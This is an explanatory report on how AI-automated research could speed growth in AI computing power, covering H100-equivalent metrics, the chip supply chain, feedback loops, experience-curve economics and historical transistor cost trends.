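# How fast automated AI research could expand computing power: experience curves, chip factories and supply limits

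## What AI compute is, and how automated research could increase it

AI compute is the computing power available for training and running artificial intelligence systems. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers install thousands of these chips in data centres and use them to train new models, to answer users' requests (called inference), and to run the experiments researchers use to find better methods. Leaders at most of the major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can buy, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI.

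AI systems do a growing share of AI research. If they came to do most of it, research labour would become cheap and plentiful, and some of it could go into increasing the supply of compute through better chip designs, better manufacturing processes or robots that build factories. But expanding compute would still require building factories, installing machines, making memory and connecting power. How fast automated research could expand the world's compute depends on which of these steps it can speed up and how long the rest take.

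### Measuring compute

Engineers rate a chip by how many operations (single additions or multiplications) it can perform per second. Chips differ so much that counting them is not very informative, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. (In 8-bit arithmetic each number takes up only eight binary digits, which is fast and precise enough for much AI work.) Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

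This conversion compares specifications on paper. Chips also differ in memory and in how quickly they move data, and Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. It can be quite misleading for running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running AI systems that work through long tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year in which 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. Growth measured in H100e may therefore understate how much useful work the newest chips add.

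Compute sold per quarter or year (a flow) is also easy to confuse with compute installed at a given moment (a stock). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million of these were running then, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million. The stock roughly tripled during 2025, while the year's additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. Together, these figures imply that chip designers sold about 13 million H100e in 2025, 5 million in 2024, and less than 2 million in the years before.

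The stock goes on growing even if the flow stops growing. Had sales stayed frozen at their 2025 level, the stock would still have risen by two thirds in 2026. And because sales have grown so quickly, most of the stock is new. If sales and stock both grow by a factor *g* each year, and few chips retire, then the share of the stock that is less than a year old is

1 − 1/*g*,

which comes to 60% when *g* is 2.5. This matters for automated research, because a better chip design improves only the chips that factories have yet to make. With a stock this young, a better design would come to dominate within a year or so of volume production.

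### What growth is made of

The compute sold in a year is the number of chips multiplied by the average performance of each:

*C* = *N* × *p*.

Growth rates multiply in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which manages production of Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65% more chips than in the quarter before, but their total compute doubled, to 2 million H100e, because the mix had shifted towards more powerful models. Average performance per chip therefore rose by a factor of about 1.2 (2 divided by 1.65).

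Performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. Total compute sold has recently grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which implies that the number of chips sold has grown by a factor of nearly 1.6 a year. Better chips and more chips therefore contribute about equally to the growth in compute. This split is rough because the performance figure describes new models at release, and the average chip sold is a slightly older model.

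A buyer would divide the same total differently, into spending on chips and price-performance, the compute that each dollar buys:

*C* = *M* × *v*.

Price-performance can improve even as chips get more expensive. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, six times as much, but the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI's price-performance series counts what buyers paid for the chip alone, not the rest of the server. Across chip generations, performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years, a growth rate of 32% a year.

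Spending has risen faster than that. Epoch AI reports that the hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest data centres, have been increasing their capital expenditure (capex) by about 70% a year. Capex is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.32 gives 2.2, a little short of the observed 2.5. An exact match isn't expected, because hyperscaler capex includes land and power equipment, and other companies also buy chips. On these numbers, about two thirds of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) came from spending more money and one third from getting more computing power per dollar. Research directly drives much of that last third. Production experience also contributes, since unit costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative output, a pattern known as the experience curve or Wright's law.

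### One chip, from design to data centre

Blackwell, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2025, begins as a design. Nvidia leads in chip design. By Epoch AI's count, it accounted for about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own chips.

Nvidia sends the chip's design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories, called fabs, print it onto silicon discs called wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC produces the logic die, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

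A logic die is of little use unless data reaches it fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor, supplies that data. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. These firms ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and logic into one unit about eight weeks before shipment, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC essentially controls the capacity for CoWoS, its version of this process, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

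The next stage is assembling the chips into servers. Most Blackwells go into racks that hold 72 of them, along with ordinary processors and networking equipment. Nvidia designs the rack, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many Nvidia servers. In figures collected by Epoch AI, analysts put the price of a first-generation Blackwell rack at $2.6 million to $3.5 million.

The rack then goes to a data centre, most likely one owned by a hyperscaler. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Installation takes weeks to months. CoreWeave, which rents out AI compute, disclosed in May 2025 that it needed about three months to start earning money from delivered hardware. Later that year, it had cut this to weeks.

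In total, a chip starts doing useful work about four to seven months after its logic die leaves the fab. This is the best case, which assumes that the fab, packaging line, memory supply and power connection all exist and have spare capacity. If any of them falls short, the scarcest one limits output.

### The current rate of growth

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI published the most recent measurement on 29 October 2026. The compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the same current rate, which equals 0.40 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) a year.

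Nine months earlier, Epoch AI had published a higher estimate of 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), equivalent to doubling every seven months. Epoch AI fitted this trend to quarterly sales, although its headline referred to total computing capacity, which suggests a stock. Both estimates therefore measure the flow, and they differ mainly because they cover different periods.

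The January estimate fits one straight line, on a logarithmic scale, to data from early 2022 to late 2025, including the boom that followed the release of ChatGPT. The rows of its data table add up to about 90,000 H100e sold in the last quarter of 2022, when the figures for Google were still incomplete, and about 530,000 a year later. From the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the quarterly total rose from 1.4 million to 3.9 million, a factor of 2.9. An average over the whole period therefore combines the faster growth of the boom with the slower growth that followed. The October estimate starts after the boom and includes more recent quarters.

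A smaller distortion may also push the January figure up. Its data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024, so these companies' chips enter the series as a sudden jump. Epoch AI judged the effect minimal because they made up less than 10% of production at the time, but in the table's rows for early 2024, their share of that quarter's compute is closer to 25%. Much of that share is Amazon's, and its numbers are the most speculative in the set.

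The choice between the two rates matters for a forecast, because five years of growth at 2.5 times a year multiplies annual sales by about 100, while five years at 3.3 times a year multiplies them by about 390. The lower rate is the better baseline because the jump of 2023 was a one-off response to a new market. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

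### Three feedback loops

All of that growth happened while people did most of the research. The effect of having AI do it instead would depend partly on what the research was about. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops through which better AI could produce still better AI.

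| Loop | Work that AI takes over | What it increases | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI developers | What a given stock of chips can achieve | About 3 months to train a new model |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Performance per chip | Many months to bring the technology into fabs and make new chips |
| Chip production | All labour, including physical labour, to build and run fabs | Number of chips | Years to build new fabs |

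The software loop raises effective compute without adding physical compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better software. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles on the same chips.

Forethought expects the loops to start in the order the table lists them. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI developers can generate the data to automate it from their own staff's work. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside a few specialised firms, and many experiments take place in a laboratory or fab. Production needs capable robots, and progress in robotics has been slow.

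These delays are round numbers based on how the industry works today, and each covers a wide range. Some software improvements need no new training run, so developers can add them to an existing model in days. In chip technology, a new Nvidia design can often go into production on existing lines without delay, whereas ASML has to build a new idea into a machine, which then has to be installed in a fab before it can make chips. Forethought also expects the delays to shrink as AI gets better at engineering. That is plausible for some of them, but it assumes progress in the physical work that AI would take over last.

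The figure for new chips is the easiest to check. Even for a finished design that needs no new equipment, it takes sixteen weeks to go from logic die to shipment, and installation brings the total to around half a year. After that, a new design spreads fast. Blackwell chips began shipping in late 2024 and made up about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2025. One quarter later, they made up nearly 70% of its revenue from computing hardware, according to Epoch AI.

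### What abundant research labour would change

The question can now be put exactly. Let *K* be the installed stock of compute and *A* the gain from better software, so that effective compute is

*E* = *A* × *K*,

and each year's sales, *N* × *p*, add to *K*. If research labour became abundant, which of *A*, *p* and *N* would rise, by how much, and how soon?

*A* could respond within months. Whether it could keep rising for long on a fixed stock of chips is disputed, partly because software researchers need compute for their experiments. *p* could respond within a year or so where a better design is enough, and more slowly where the improvement depends on new manufacturing equipment. Even then, the higher *p* would raise *K* gradually. At the present growth rate, if a new design doubled the performance of every chip sold from a certain day on, the installed stock would be 37% larger after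 six months than it would otherwise have been, and 60% larger after a year.

*N* is the hardest to increase through research alone. Research can help a little without new fabs, for instance by raising yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work), and chip designers can outbid phone makers for wafers from existing fabs. Beyond that, making more chips requires more fabs, which take years to build, more machines and memory from the few firms that make them, and more money. Total capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI. Better research lowers the price of each unit of compute, but companies will keep raising their total spending only if AI earns enough to pay for it, or looks likely to.

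## Experience curves: the formula, how it is fitted and how well it forecasts

Research and production experience both make compute cheaper. The experience curve sums up the apparent effect of production experience in a single number. It works reasonably well for projecting costs when production and research both grow at their usual pace, but it is much less reliable if research suddenly speeds up.

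The method comes from aircraft manufacturing. Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967) dates the start of Wright's work to 1922. Wright plotted the cost of aeroplanes against their number in the production sequence. On ordinary axes, cost dropped steeply and then levelled out. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the points lay close to a straight line, and each doubling in the number of aeroplanes cut labour cost by about 20%. Wright had very little data. One series covered fewer than 150 aeroplanes and another fewer than 40, according to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*.

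Wright thought that workers became more proficient, that longer runs spread machine set-up time over more aeroplanes, and that better tooling let less skilled workers do the job. Thompson points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012) that only one of these explanations is clearly about learning. The others could equally describe economies of scale, which give a factory with a high rate of output lower unit costs however much it has made before.

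In 1968 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) turned Wright's observation into a general rule for business, asserting that all costs fall by 20–30% with each doubling of cumulative production, without limit. Its evidence came from semiconductors, according to BCG's *The Experience Curve*. Thompson accepts the correlation as one of the best-documented in economics, but finds little direct evidence that organisational learning causes it.

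### The formula

An experience curve has the form

cost = *C*₀ × (*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−α).

*Q* is cumulative production, which counts every unit made so far. *C*₀ is what a unit cost when cumulative production stood at *Q*₀, and α sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling *Q* multiplies cost by 2^(−α), so the percentage saved per doubling is

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−α).

An α of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%, and an α of 1 gives 50%. Most published learning rates lie between 5% and 40% (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018, *Wright meets Markowitz*). For minerals and fossil fuels, α is mostly close to zero because their costs have not fallen much over the long run.

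Wright measured cost as the average for all aeroplanes built so far, while most later work uses the cost of the latest unit. If the average follows the curve, the latest unit costs about (1 − α) times the average, which is a third less at a 20% learning rate. Both lines have the same slope once production is well under way, but confusing them gives the wrong level of costs.

A product's parts also get cheaper at different speeds, which a single α doesn't capture. Colasuonno reports a 1952 study by Werner Hirsch in which labour fell by about 13% per doubling in machining and 25% in assembly. If a product's cost is initially split equally between the two, its overall learning rate starts at about 19%. After ten doublings, machining makes up four fifths of the remaining cost, and the learning rate is down to 15%. An AI chip combines logic, memory and packaging, so its curve could flatten in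 the same way if one of these improves more slowly than the rest.

### Fitting the curve

Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

log(cost) = log *C*₀ − α × log(*Q*/*Q*₀).

The analyst plots log cost against log cumulative production, finds the line with the smallest squared errors, and reads α off the slope.

Mishina did this for the B-17 bombers that Boeing built in Seattle, using 40 months of data starting in September 1941. Direct labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours to 15,316 by August 1944. The fitted α was 0.472, a learning rate of 27.9%, and the line accounted for 92% of the variation in log hours. By December 1944, after Boeing had begun to switch the plant to another bomber, hours per airframe had risen to 21,357. A curve of this form cannot reproduce such an increase, because it predicts fewer hours as cumulative production rises, and cumulative production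 never falls. The errors were also correlated from month to month, so the 40 points held less information than 40 independent points would have.

Correlated errors are common in this literature. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, deal with them by fitting yearly changes instead of levels:

change in log(cost) = −α × change in log(*Q*) + shock.

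If *X* is the yearly change in log(*Q*) and *Y* is the yearly change in log(cost), the best estimate of α is −Σ*XY* / Σ*X*². Analysts who fit levels assume that cost returns to the line after a shock, such as a jump in material prices. Those who fit yearly changes instead assume that the shock stays in the cost permanently and that later shocks add to it, so their long-range forecasts are much less certain.

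Fitting an experience curve also requires an estimate of how many units were made before the data begin. Lafond and colleagues assume that production had always grown at its later average rate, so they estimate prior production as the first year's output divided by the growth rate. For slow-growing products, this guess can largely determine the result. Their α for milk is 2.59, which would be a learning rate of 83%. It is this high because cumulative output grew by only 0.7% a year, not because dairy farmers learned unusually fast. Their performance improved by about 2% a year, and α is roughly that rate divided by the growth rate of cumulative output.

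### From cumulative production to calendar time

Suppose cumulative production grows at a steady rate *g*, so that after *t* years *Q* = *Q*₀ × e^(*gt*). Substituting this into the formula gives

cost = *C*₀ × e^(−α*gt*).

Cost falls at a rate of α*g* a year. Both rates are continuously compounded, so growth of 2.5 times a year means a *g* of ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Cost can fall faster only if production grows faster or the curve itself changes, either through a higher α or a drop in cost at a given level of cumulative production.

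This illustration assumes a learning rate of 20%, which is not a published estimate for AI chips. If cumulative production grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the recent rate for AI compute, it doubles log₂ 2.5 = 1.32 times a year. Cost then falls by about 25% a year, because each year multiplies it by 0.8^1.32 = 0.745. To achieve two years of cost reduction in one year on the same curve, manufacturers would have to expand cumulative production by a factor of 6.25 a year. If production growth stayed the same, the learning rate would have to be 36%.

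Progress slows even if sales only stop growing. If they stayed at the 2025 level of 13 million H100e a year, the cumulative total of 20 million would take a year and a half to double, three more years to double again, and another six to double a third time.

Falling costs also feed back into production, because the same budget buys more. If spending grows at rate *s* and cost falls at rate α*g*, then the quantity bought grows at *g* = *s* + α*g*, which gives

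*g* = *s* / (1 − α).

At a 20% learning rate, the feedback makes compute purchases grow about 1.5 times as fast as spending, in logarithmic terms. If spending rose by 70% a year, as hyperscalers' capital spending recently has, it would buy about 2.2 times as much compute each year as the year before, provided that factories could supply it. The feedback becomes explosive only as α approaches 1, which corresponds to a 50% learning rate, higher than nearly all published values. Production experience alone can therefore amplify growth in compute but is unlikely to make it explosive.

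The learning rate and the growth in production must be measured in the same unit. A 25% annual fall in the cost of an H100e corresponds to a learning rate of 20% per doubling of H100e, whose number grows 2.5-fold a year, but 35% per doubling of chips, whose number grows only about 1.6-fold. Combining the 35% rate with 2.5-fold growth would greatly overstate future progress.

### Why Wright's law is hard to distinguish from Moore's law

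Moore's law originally described the growing number of components on a chip. In the forecasting literature, the name covers any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year:

cost = *B* × e^(−*mt*),

where *B* is the starting cost and *m* the annual rate of decline. Under Moore's law cost depends on time, and production plays no part. Yet in 1979 Devendra Sahal showed that if cumulative production happens to grow exponentially at rate *g*, one can eliminate *t* from the two equations and arrive at Wright's law, with

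α = *m*/*g*.

An experience curve can therefore fit well even if nobody learns anything from production. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, solar panel prices fell at a rate of 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.318. The ratio of these rates is 0.381, almost the same as the exponent of 0.380 found by fitting the experience curve directly.

The same arithmetic works for AI chips. Epoch AI's figure of a 32% annual gain in price-performance means a 24% annual fall in cost per unit of performance. Combined with 2.5-fold growth, that implies a learning rate of about 19%, close to the 20% assumed above. But this is hardly evidence that production made the chips cheaper, because the two trends cover different periods and any pair of steady trends would produce some learning rate.

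Cumulative production smooths out most of the ups and downs in annual production that could help show which law is right, because it is a running total and one unusual year changes it only a little. Lafond and colleagues show that if annual production grows at an average rate *g* and its growth rate fluctuates with variance σ², the growth rate of cumulative production has a variance of only about σ² × tanh(*g*/2). For the memory chips in their data, the standard deviation of growth was 25 percentage points for annual production and 13 for cumulative production.

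### How well the forecasts did

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used a method economists call hindcasting, in which they fitted each law to the data up to some past year and compared its forecasts with later costs. They repeated this for many pairs of forecast and target years, which gave them 37,745 forecast errors.

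Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The researchers measure forecast error in powers of ten and model its square root, which starts at 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the law, and grows by about 0.025 for each year ahead. Starting from 0.17, a typical forecast would be wrong by a factor of about 1.2 after five years, 1.5 after ten and 2.8 after twenty.

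One of the other laws relates cost to annual output alone, as a pure economies-of-scale account would. It forecast worse than Wright's law over short periods, so cumulative production provides some information about cost that annual output does not. But the difference was modest, so economies of scale probably account for a good part of what people call learning.

Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test on 51 technologies, mostly from the same database. They fitted each curve to six years of data and forecast up to twenty years ahead. They also derived how large the errors should be if the model is right. With the correlation between successive shocks that they found on average, the variance of the error in log cost is roughly

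1.37 × σ² × (τ + τ²/*m*),

where τ is the number of years ahead, *m* is now the number of yearly changes in the data and σ is the size of a typical yearly shock. The τ term comes from future shocks piling up. The τ²/*m* term comes from having estimated the slope wrongly in the first place, which is why short records are so costly for long forecasts. The actual errors were about as large as the formula predicts.

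If cumulative production of solar panels keeps growing by 37% a year, the formula's central forecast is a 70% fall in price over ten years. With four decades of data, the 95% range runs from a fall of about 90% to almost no fall. With six years of data, the range would include a price rise of more than 80%. Records of AI chip sales by company go back only to 2022, so the range for a curve fitted to them alone would be closer to the six-year case.

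In both tests, the Wright's law forecasts used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to predict too. Even with this unfair advantage, they were only slightly more accurate than forecasts from a plain time trend. An earlier test by Stephan Alberth had found Wright's law vastly better, but Lafond and colleagues used more technologies and normalised the errors so that they could pool volatile and stable products. Their result agrees with that of Nagy and colleagues.

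Both laws probably look better in this sample than they would across all technologies. Lafond and colleagues took most of their series from published experience curves, and kept only technologies that had improved significantly and whose production had grown. Products that stalled or disappeared rarely get an experience curve. The researchers warn of strong sample bias and think the classic 20% figure is almost surely a result of it. For AI chips this is less of a problem if the learning rate comes from the chip industry's own history, but even after a long record of success, the next ten doublings may not resemble the last ten.

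### Separating cause from effect

Whether Wright's law or Moore's law is true may not matter much while production grows at its usual rate, but it matters a great deal when growth changes. Nagy and colleagues give the example of solar production suddenly growing faster. Costs would then fall faster under Wright's law, but would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law. Their database has too few cases of this kind to show which law is right.

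There is a further difficulty, which is that low prices attract buyers. If demand responds to price, a fall in cost for any reason will raise production, and the data will show the two moving together. William Nordhaus captured this in a small model. Let costs fall at rate *a* for reasons unrelated to production, let demand grow at rate *d* on its own, and let each 1% cut in price raise demand by ε%. If production experience has no effect whatsoever, the analyst will still measure

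α = *a* / (*a*ε + *d*).

If *a* and *d* are both 10% a year and ε is 1, this gives an α of 0.5. The analyst would report a learning rate of 29% when the true rate is zero.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies US military production in the Second World War because demand there did not depend on price. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, and a War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". If costs fell as output rose, the main reason can't have been that lower prices increased demand.

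During the war, cumulative production also stopped growing smoothly and exponentially over time, because orders rose sharply, levelled off and then dropped. For example, Ford began producing its M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours needed per car kept falling more or less continuously. A rule based on the current rate of output would have predicted rising costs when output dropped.

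The researchers assembled three datasets. In each, they estimated how much of each monthly change in cost was associated with growth in experience and how much with a time trend common to all products in the set. The table lists their exponents as learning rates.

| Data | Series used | Average fall per month | Learning rate without time trend | Learning rate with time trend | Share of fall due to time trend |
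|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 6.6% | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 0.8% | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by military branch | 7 | 0.8% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience and the passage of time each accounted for roughly half of the decline. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also describes the two shares as roughly similar. An ordinary experience curve, which leaves out the time trend, would have overstated the effect of experience in every set, by nearly a factor of two for unit costs and contract prices.

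The labour data are the most robust of the three, but they cover hours rather than total cost, and manufacturers were also installing a lot of new machinery. In the contract data, the effect of experience is not statistically significant once the time trend is included, and it disappears when each branch has its own trend. The results also depend on assumptions about pre-war production, although Lafond and colleagues needed implausible assumptions to raise the time trend's share above about 70%.

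Mishina's bomber plant suggests the opposite, since productivity there stopped improving when Boeing cut production, but the wartime data as a whole did not show this pattern. On balance, the wartime study is good evidence that making more of a product lowers its cost, and that the usual learning rate overstates this effect. The study's proportions can't safely be applied to AI chips, because wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, whereas chip companies keep replacing theirs.

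### Adding research to the curve

The wartime time trend covers everything that lowered costs without depending on experience with the product, such as ideas from other industries, so it doesn't isolate the effect of research. The experience term can also include some of that effect, because firms that make more of a product often spend more on improving it, and Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research figures for each product. They review a study of a chemicals producer by Gavin Sinclair and co-authors, which found the tightest link between experience and cost in products that had their own research projects, and that expected production had made this research worth doing.

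The obvious remedy is a two-factor learning curve, which adds a term for the stock of past research, *R*, usually measured as cumulative spending:

cost = *C*₀ × (*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−α) × (*R*/*R*₀)^(−β).

If production grows at rate *g* and the research stock at rate *r*, cost falls at rate α*g* + β*r*. Research can lower costs even if factories make no more units, and the exponent β measures how strongly research does so.

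β is hard to estimate because production and research usually both grow smoothly, so many combinations of α and β fit the past equally well. Sahal's identity holds for the same reason. Patrik Söderholm and Thomas Sundqvist found in energy data that when a model includes both research and a time trend, the trend tends to absorb the effect of research. Extra terms can also make forecasts worse. Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's combination of time and cumulative production from their comparison because its forecasts had large, erratic errors, even though it fitted past data well.

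Two experience curves can fit the past exactly and still give very different forecasts if research speeds up. Suppose that each year cost has fallen by 25%, cumulative production has grown 2.5-fold and the research stock has grown by 20%. One analyst attributes the whole fall in cost to production, which gives a learning rate of 20% and a β of zero. Another attributes half of it (on a logarithmic scale) to research, which gives a learning rate of 11% and a β of 0.81. If research effort then rises tenfold overnight, annual additions to the research stock go from 20% to 200% of the existing stock, so the stock triples in the first year. The first analyst still expects cost to fall by 25% that year, while the second expects it to fall by 65%.

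### A sudden rise in research labour

Historical data are little help in choosing between these two analysts. Research and production mostly grew together in the data behind ordinary experience curves, so a learning rate fitted to those data includes the effect of the usual amount of research. If AI made research labour abundant while production grew at its old pace, costs would probably fall faster than the old curve predicts. Wartime costs fell substantially for reasons other than experience with the product, so production is unlikely to be the only thing that lowers costs. But that finding gives no value for β, and even a reliable estimate from the past would come from periods when research stocks grew by perhaps tens of per cent a year, rather than tripling.

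β also measures what research *spending* achieves. Chip companies spend their research budgets on laboratory equipment, test wafers and computing time as well as on people. If labour alone becomes abundant, the other inputs may hold progress back, and the effect would be smaller than that of a tenfold increase in the whole budget. Some knowledge also comes only from running a production line, and more researchers cannot get it much faster than the line turns out chips.

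Where the curve does help is in working out what follows once research has lowered costs. Let research cut costs at an additional rate *a*, on top of what experience delivers. The feedback between cost and production then gives

*g* = (*s* + *a*) / (1 − α),

so each extra unit of *a* raises the growth of compute by 1/(1 − α). Take an *a* of 0.2, which means that research alone lowers costs by a further 18% a year, and let spending grow as before. With a learning rate of 20%, growth in compute would rise from 2.5 times a year to about 3.4. With a learning rate of 11%, it would rise to about 3.2. The disputed learning rate makes little difference here. Nearly everything depends on *a*, and on whether factories can deliver what buyers could then afford. Estimating *a* takes direct evidence of what chip researchers have achieved for a given amount of effort.

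## How fast AI research could improve the chips themselves

For seventy years, engineers have been making transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's arithmetic and store its data, cheaper. Comparing this fall in cost with the research that produced it is the best available guide to what more research labour could achieve. The cost of logic has fallen more slowly since about 2012, but buyers of AI chips have still gotten roughly 30% more compute per dollar each year.

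### Transistor costs since 1954

Revenue per transistor has fallen since 1954 as the total number ever made has grown, following a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, according to SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry. In 2019 it was still falling by about 32% a year. Chipmakers rarely disclose what a transistor costs them, so the curve uses revenue instead. As a result, a shortage can look like a technical setback. For example, revenue per transistor rose above the line between 2016 and 2018 because memory was scarce.

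This line mostly reflects memory chips. Scientific American reported in the mid-2010s that twenty years of growth in data storage had shifted the mix of transistors from half logic and half memory to 0.4% logic and 99.6% memory. In SemiWiki's separate figures for the two, memory transistors are far more numerous and far cheaper than logic transistors, and processor prices fell by less than 32% a year.

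There are also proper estimates of the learning rate for memory chips. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of DRAM, the working memory of computers, from 1974 to 1992 and found an average learning rate of 20% per doubling of cumulative output. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds weaker learning when its model accounts for firms making several generations at once. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, the curve comes from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs, so production volume itself may not cause the learning. AI could take over some of this work.

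These estimates describe one generation of chips getting cheaper as factories make more of it. Much of the long-run fall in cost came from moving to the next generation. Flamm (2017), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, breaks it into two parts:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of working silicon × silicon area per transistor.

From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, a new generation of manufacturing technology, called a node, arrived about every three years and halved the area of a transistor. Processing became more expensive with each node, but chipmakers periodically moved to larger wafers, which kept the cost per area nearly constant. The cost per transistor therefore halved every three years, falling 21% a year. When nodes began arriving every two years, it fell almost 30% a year.

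Both parts of the formula later got worse. According to Intel's figures for 2002 to 2012, transistor area shrank by 38% per node instead of 50%, mainly because the wiring between transistors became more complex. Processing cost per area rose 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014. Intel had expected larger wafers to bring it down again, but they never came. Intel's cost per transistor still fell by 89% over those twelve years, or 17% a year.

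Companies that rent factory capacity fared worse. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom all complained that their costs had nearly stopped falling. Nvidia and AMD skipped a node altogether and waited five years for the next one. Flamm's price data show a slowdown in most of the industry:

| Product | Earlier change in price per year | Later change in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM (Korean exports) | −38% (2005–2011) | +2% (2011–2016) |
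| Flash memory (Korean exports) | −27% (2005–2011) | −13% (2011–2016) |
| Microprocessors (US producers) | nearly −50% (late 1990s to mid-2000s) | about −3% (mid-2010s) |

Prices also depend on competition, and US statisticians published little about how they built the microprocessor index, so the last row is the least certain. Memory's lead over logic in the 2010s may not carry over to AI chips, because most of it came from flash, which stores files and could be stacked in dozens of layers. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI chips consists of DRAM, whose price had stopped falling.

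### Learning rates for AI chips

AI chips avoided much of this slowdown because their work is easy to divide. Around 2004, designers could no longer keep raising processor speeds without overheating the chips, so they used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Most software is hard to split between them. According to Flamm, Intel's desktop processors got 58% faster each year on a standard set of programs in the late 1990s, but only 17% faster each year after 2005. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplications that can run side by side, so more transistors translate almost directly into more compute.

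Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, estimated that price-performance for leading AI hardware improves by about 30% a year. Epoch AI calculated the price per chip by dividing the price of an eight-chip server by eight and adjusting for inflation. If cumulative output grows 2.5-fold a year, or 1.32 doublings, the implied learning rate is 1 − (1/1.30)^(1/1.32) = 18%, almost the same as the 19% implied by a 32% annual gain.

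A newer estimate by Epoch AI puts the gain higher, at 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). It covers all the AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025, weighted by spending. At 2.5-fold annual growth, this would imply a learning rate of 26%. But sales grew faster in those years, and cumulative output rose about tenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, which lowers the learning rate to 21%. Nearly all of the improvement also came in one jump, so this three-year record is a weak basis for a trend. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

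More fundamentally, compute is a poor unit for an experience curve because a better design counts as more production. If a company sold the same number of chips at the same price every year and improved only their design, its output of compute would grow exactly as fast as its price-performance. An analyst would then find a learning rate of 50%, even if the company had not become any better at manufacturing. Nagy and colleagues noted a similar difficulty with transistors, since a transistor in a modern chip is a different product from earlier ones.

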